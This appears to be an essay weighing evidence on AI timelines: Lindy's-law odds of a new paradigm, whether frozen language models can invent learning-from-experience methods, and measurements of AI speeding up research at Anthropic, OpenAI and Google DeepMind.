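In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026) grants the sceptics more than Kokotajlo does. He argues that even if language models can never become general AI, and the field needs something as new as they once were, general AI could still be close, because advances of that size have come fairly often. He dates modern deep learning to 2010 and the transformer to 2017.

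He estimates the wait with *Lindy's Law*, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. If t years have passed since the last advance, his figures match this formula:

chance of the next one within n years = n / (n + t)

Nine years after the transformer, the chance of an equally large advance is 25% within the next three years and 50% within the next nine. The chance of an advance as large as deep learning is 25% within a little over five years.

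The answer depends on where one starts counting. Researchers first saw networks forget old skills more than 35 years ago, and they still have no general remedy. The last row below applies Alexander's rule to that problem:

| Starting point | Years so far | Chance within 5 years | Even odds after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The transformer | 9 | 36% | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning | 16 | 24% | 16 years |
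| First evidence of catastrophic forgetting | 35 | 13% | 35 years |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, because for most of those years few people worked on the problem and their networks were tiny. Alexander points out that the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate, and he expects AI to add to it. The rule makes it unreasonable to be sure that the missing method is decades away, but it gives no strong reason to expect the method soon.

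Alexander also expects a new method to spread quickly. Developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and the large computers now exist. He thinks that if scaling stopped working, laboratories would spend a few confused months trying ideas they already had, and progress would then resume where it had stopped.

This assumes that developers would notice a stall. Frozen models can keep getting better at tests, and earn more every quarter, without learning anything on the job. Alexander himself says that laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while scaling the old one still produces results, so the success of frozen models could delay the search for a new one. But laboratories haven't ignored the problem, and Anthropic was already working on it in February.

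### A researcher without a child's ability to learn

In his December 2025 essay, Patel considered a plan to build a superhuman AI researcher, an "automated Ilya" named after Sutskever, and have a million copies work on the problem of learning from experience. He compared the plan to the old joke about losing money on every sale and making it up in volume. He found it "super implausible" that a system without a child's basic learning abilities would discover the algorithm behind general intelligence, which humans have sought for most of a century.

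Inventors generally don't need to have the ability they are trying to build. The engineers whose chess computer first beat a world champion would have lost to him themselves. Evolution also produced human learning without understanding anything, by keeping small changes that worked.

But Patel's doubt also applies to research as a job. A researcher spends months finding out which ideas fail and why, and develops a sense of which ones deserve an expensive experiment. A model that kept none of this would try the same failed ideas again. How much it would lose depends on how well notes can replace experience, and here AI research has an advantage over video editing. Much like the software engineering that Patel exempted from his worry about summaries, it leaves code, logs and charts of results, though a researcher's taste in problems is harder to write down.

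Patel also infers from the laboratories' spending that they don't expect to automate research soon, because they are teaching models to make slides and an automated researcher doesn't need a consultant's skill with PowerPoint. But a company that expected to automate research in two years could still profit until then by selling models that make slides.

Steven Byrnes doubts that frozen models can learn at length in their context windows, and expects general AI to come from a different kind of algorithm, closer to whatever the human cortex runs. He guesses that superintelligence might take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research after such an algorithm first does something impressive. By his account, *AI 2027* assumed millions of person-years.

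Greenblatt replied that a weaker version of the algorithm would come first and that developers would combine it with language models. He pointed out that Go programs took years to progress from matching skilled players to matching the best. Byrnes thinks that adding imitation of human text would hold the new algorithm back.

This disagreement affects how much help frozen models could give. If Greenblatt is right, somebody will publish a method that partly works, and models can improve it through thousands of small experiments. If Byrnes is right, there will be little to improve until someone has the central idea, so the models would have to find that idea themselves.

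### Bets on other methods

Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes two well-known researchers who have each raised more than $1 billion to pursue alternatives to language models. One of them, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has launched AMI Labs to develop *world models*, which learn to predict how a situation will change. His design compresses what it observes into a more abstract description and predicts that, rather than every word or pixel. LeCun and his colleagues envision a second system that acts, learns from the consequences and applies the lessons to new situations. A robot using an early version moved objects it had never seen before.

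David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind and studied under Richard Sutton, founded Ineffable Intelligence. His program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without examples of human games, and beat the best conventional chess engine. Silver now wants a system that learns everything from experience. AlphaZero's way of learning might help a system fold a protein, even though the chess tactics it learned wouldn't.

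Both programmes aim at something close to what Patel finds missing, but a system that learns from experience may still need a great deal of it. Waymo's driving system has travelled more than 200 million miles, which Transformer equates to hundreds of human lifetimes, and billions more in simulation. An AI editor that needed hundreds of lifetimes of corrections would be no use to the producer. Neither company has a product that could test the idea, and the head of another start-up calls today's general world models "sort of GPT-2 equivalents".

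The large laboratories are hedging too. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, sees a roughly 50% chance that the field still needs one or two big ideas. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, to study new architectures. These examples show that well-informed people think something may be missing, but they are little evidence of whether humans or models will find it first.

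### What a proof requires

Mathematics provides the best evidence that frozen models can have new ideas. In November 2026 a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. A month earlier, OpenAI had posted solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), its model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each.

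One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the answers to hard problems. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Byrnes had counted the proof as evidence for his view that models gave mathematicians no useful new concepts. The construction makes it hard to argue that a model must learn for months before it can produce anything deeply original, though it isn't a new branch of mathematics.

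A frozen model can find a proof partly because it can store its progress in mathematics as text. Once it has proved a lemma, it can use the lemma in any later session without a record of how it found it. Research into learning produces fewer results that can be reused this way. For example, a note that a method failed in one experiment doesn't establish that it will fail with more data or a larger model.

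Mathematicians also know what counts as success before they start, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. But there is no agreed test of how well a system learns a job over six months. The inventor of a new learning method would have to design one, or risk improving a score that has little to do with work.

Failed attempts also cost less in mathematics than in research on learning methods. OpenAI's model made progress on about 9% of its problems, or one in 11. If the same share of its ideas for learning methods turned out to be useful, and each test took an hour on eight rented chips, at $24, each success would cost about $260. If each test required a $10 million training run, each success would cost about $110 million.

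Some ideas need to be tested in large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A sparse model might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and four times as efficient in a run with 100,000 times the computation. An automated researcher that tried only the small run might discard the idea. Davidson still thinks this slows self-improvement only a little, based on his guess about how companies measure their progress.

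Simulation can shorten some long experiments. At 50 tokens a second, a model could work through the 12 million tokens of a simulated six months in the office in less than three days. But a real producer would still need six months to react to six months of clips, and a simulated producer may not share her taste.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found capabilities improving about twice as fast as before. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

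The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

Even a doubling of total AI progress would imply a much larger change in the researchers' work, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. AI improves because developers use more computing power and find better algorithms. If each contributes half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, total progress can double only if algorithmic progress triples. If algorithms contribute two thirds, algorithmic progress has to be 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

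Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

pace of algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If only labour speeds up, it has to rise by the square of the desired gain, or four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates about ten times, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

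By the same formula, the four- to fivefold pace in Kokotajlo's forecast would need 16 to 25 times the labour, and more as ideas got harder to find. That is roughly double Cotra's estimate for today, so the forecast looks less extravagant than it did in 2025. The formula also suggests that a hundred times the labour would make algorithms improve only ten times as fast unless the laboratory could also run more experiments.

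Other estimates of the effect on researchers are much lower. Amodei's February guess for Anthropic's work overall was 15 to 20%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by the second quarter the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa argues in METR's notes that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase still implies that coding agents alone more than double what a researcher gets done. No public figure separates the effect on code from the effect on ideas, which are harder to count.

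Large-scale reinforcement learning may instead explain the doubling. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents for that one, because they weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's models had theirs only in late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

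METR's view of late 2025 is compatible with this. Anthropic removed some of the evidence, including METR's reasons for crediting AI with the more recent progress, so outsiders can't settle the matter yet. If reinforcement learning caused a single step up, Anthropic's pace should now level off at about twice the old one, but if AI assistance is the main cause, the pace should keep rising as the models improve.

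Models had more mixed results as researchers in METR's public tests. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat skilled people at coding and optimisation, the sort of work that improves an existing method. The models did worse at judgement. Newsroom America reports that they fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. They also failed to design useful evaluations, which matters more here because a model can't optimise for learning on the job until somebody has designed a good test of it.

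### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, the loss on that token is −ln p, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and 80% gives 0.22. The published figure is an average over many tokens. *Perplexity* is the same measure on another scale.

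Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most other techniques in AI only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. He released the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from the company's codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token had been rising by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

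*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. The recent fall in loss doesn't establish that this has begun. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) gives a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated human research all at once, and used spare computing power.

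The earlier data fit that account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A company that catches up after a long pause will improve quickly for a while, with or without AI researchers. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

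Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Lorica reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and stressed that loss doesn't depend on that stage. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that open reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open models.

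Loss can also fall quickly without a matching jump in ability. In December METR suggested why OpenAI's loss broke its trend while two broad capability indexes did not. Its hypothesis, summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

Pretraining can also progress faster without new ways of learning. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Small runs may understate the value of designs that help more at larger scale. Still, a frozen model could speed up pretraining a great deal by selecting and cleaning documents,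 without making progress toward an algorithm that learns from one producer's remarks.

### Google's two answers

Google DeepMind found much less acceleration than METR found at Anthropic. In October, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that the company saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen steadily. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to increased computing power and organisational investment.

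About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. If every change took equal effort, and the other 12% took no human time, the same staff could handle about 14% more changes. They could handle many more if steering usually took only a few words of instruction, so we can't tell from the percentage alone how much work AI saved.

*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that by the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, was calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The situation may have changed between the October finding and his statement. AI could also do a large share of the work behind each model without making models improve faster than before, for example if each gain has become harder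 to find. The October finding deserves more weight for the period it covers, because it came with measurements and the November statement was a remark in an interview.

### How much shorter might the wait be?

None of these gains directly concerns learning after deployment. METR measured how quickly scores on well-defined tasks rose across Anthropic's successive models, and OpenAI measured how well its models predict code before release. Google DeepMind tracked its own capability index and the share of its programming done by humans. All of these figures could improve even if models retained no more from each session than they did before. Better prediction may help a model use its context, but it doesn't let the model carry anything over to the next session.

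A laboratory could easily test this directly by giving a frozen model the scenarios that Fallah and colleagues used for CLaaS. The model would have to invent a training loop that beats the best human-designed one, which reached 61.2% on scenarios not yet seen in training. The experiments are cheap and a program scores every attempt, so today's models should do well at this kind of research. Success would make it likely that frozen models can improve methods for short, repetitive work. It would be weaker evidence about jobs where feedback is rare and takes months to arrive.

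Until someone runs such tests, the general pace of research is only a rough guide. Patel's even-odds date can be read as the middle of 2032, about five and a half years away. If his forecast assumed ordinary progress, and the search for human-like learning now went two to three times as fast, as Cotra estimates for algorithms at Anthropic, the date would move to between late 2028 and late 2029. The lower estimate is that overall progress is 1.4 times as fast. By Cotra's reasoning, this implies that algorithms improve 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, which would move the date to the first half of 2030.

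The calculation assumes that inventing the missing method takes a fixed amount of work, so any speed-up makes it arrive sooner. That is reasonable if the method will come from many small improvements to adapters, training loops and memory, as Greenblatt's view suggests. But if it depends on a single idea that current research isn't approaching, running the same experiments faster could barely change the date.
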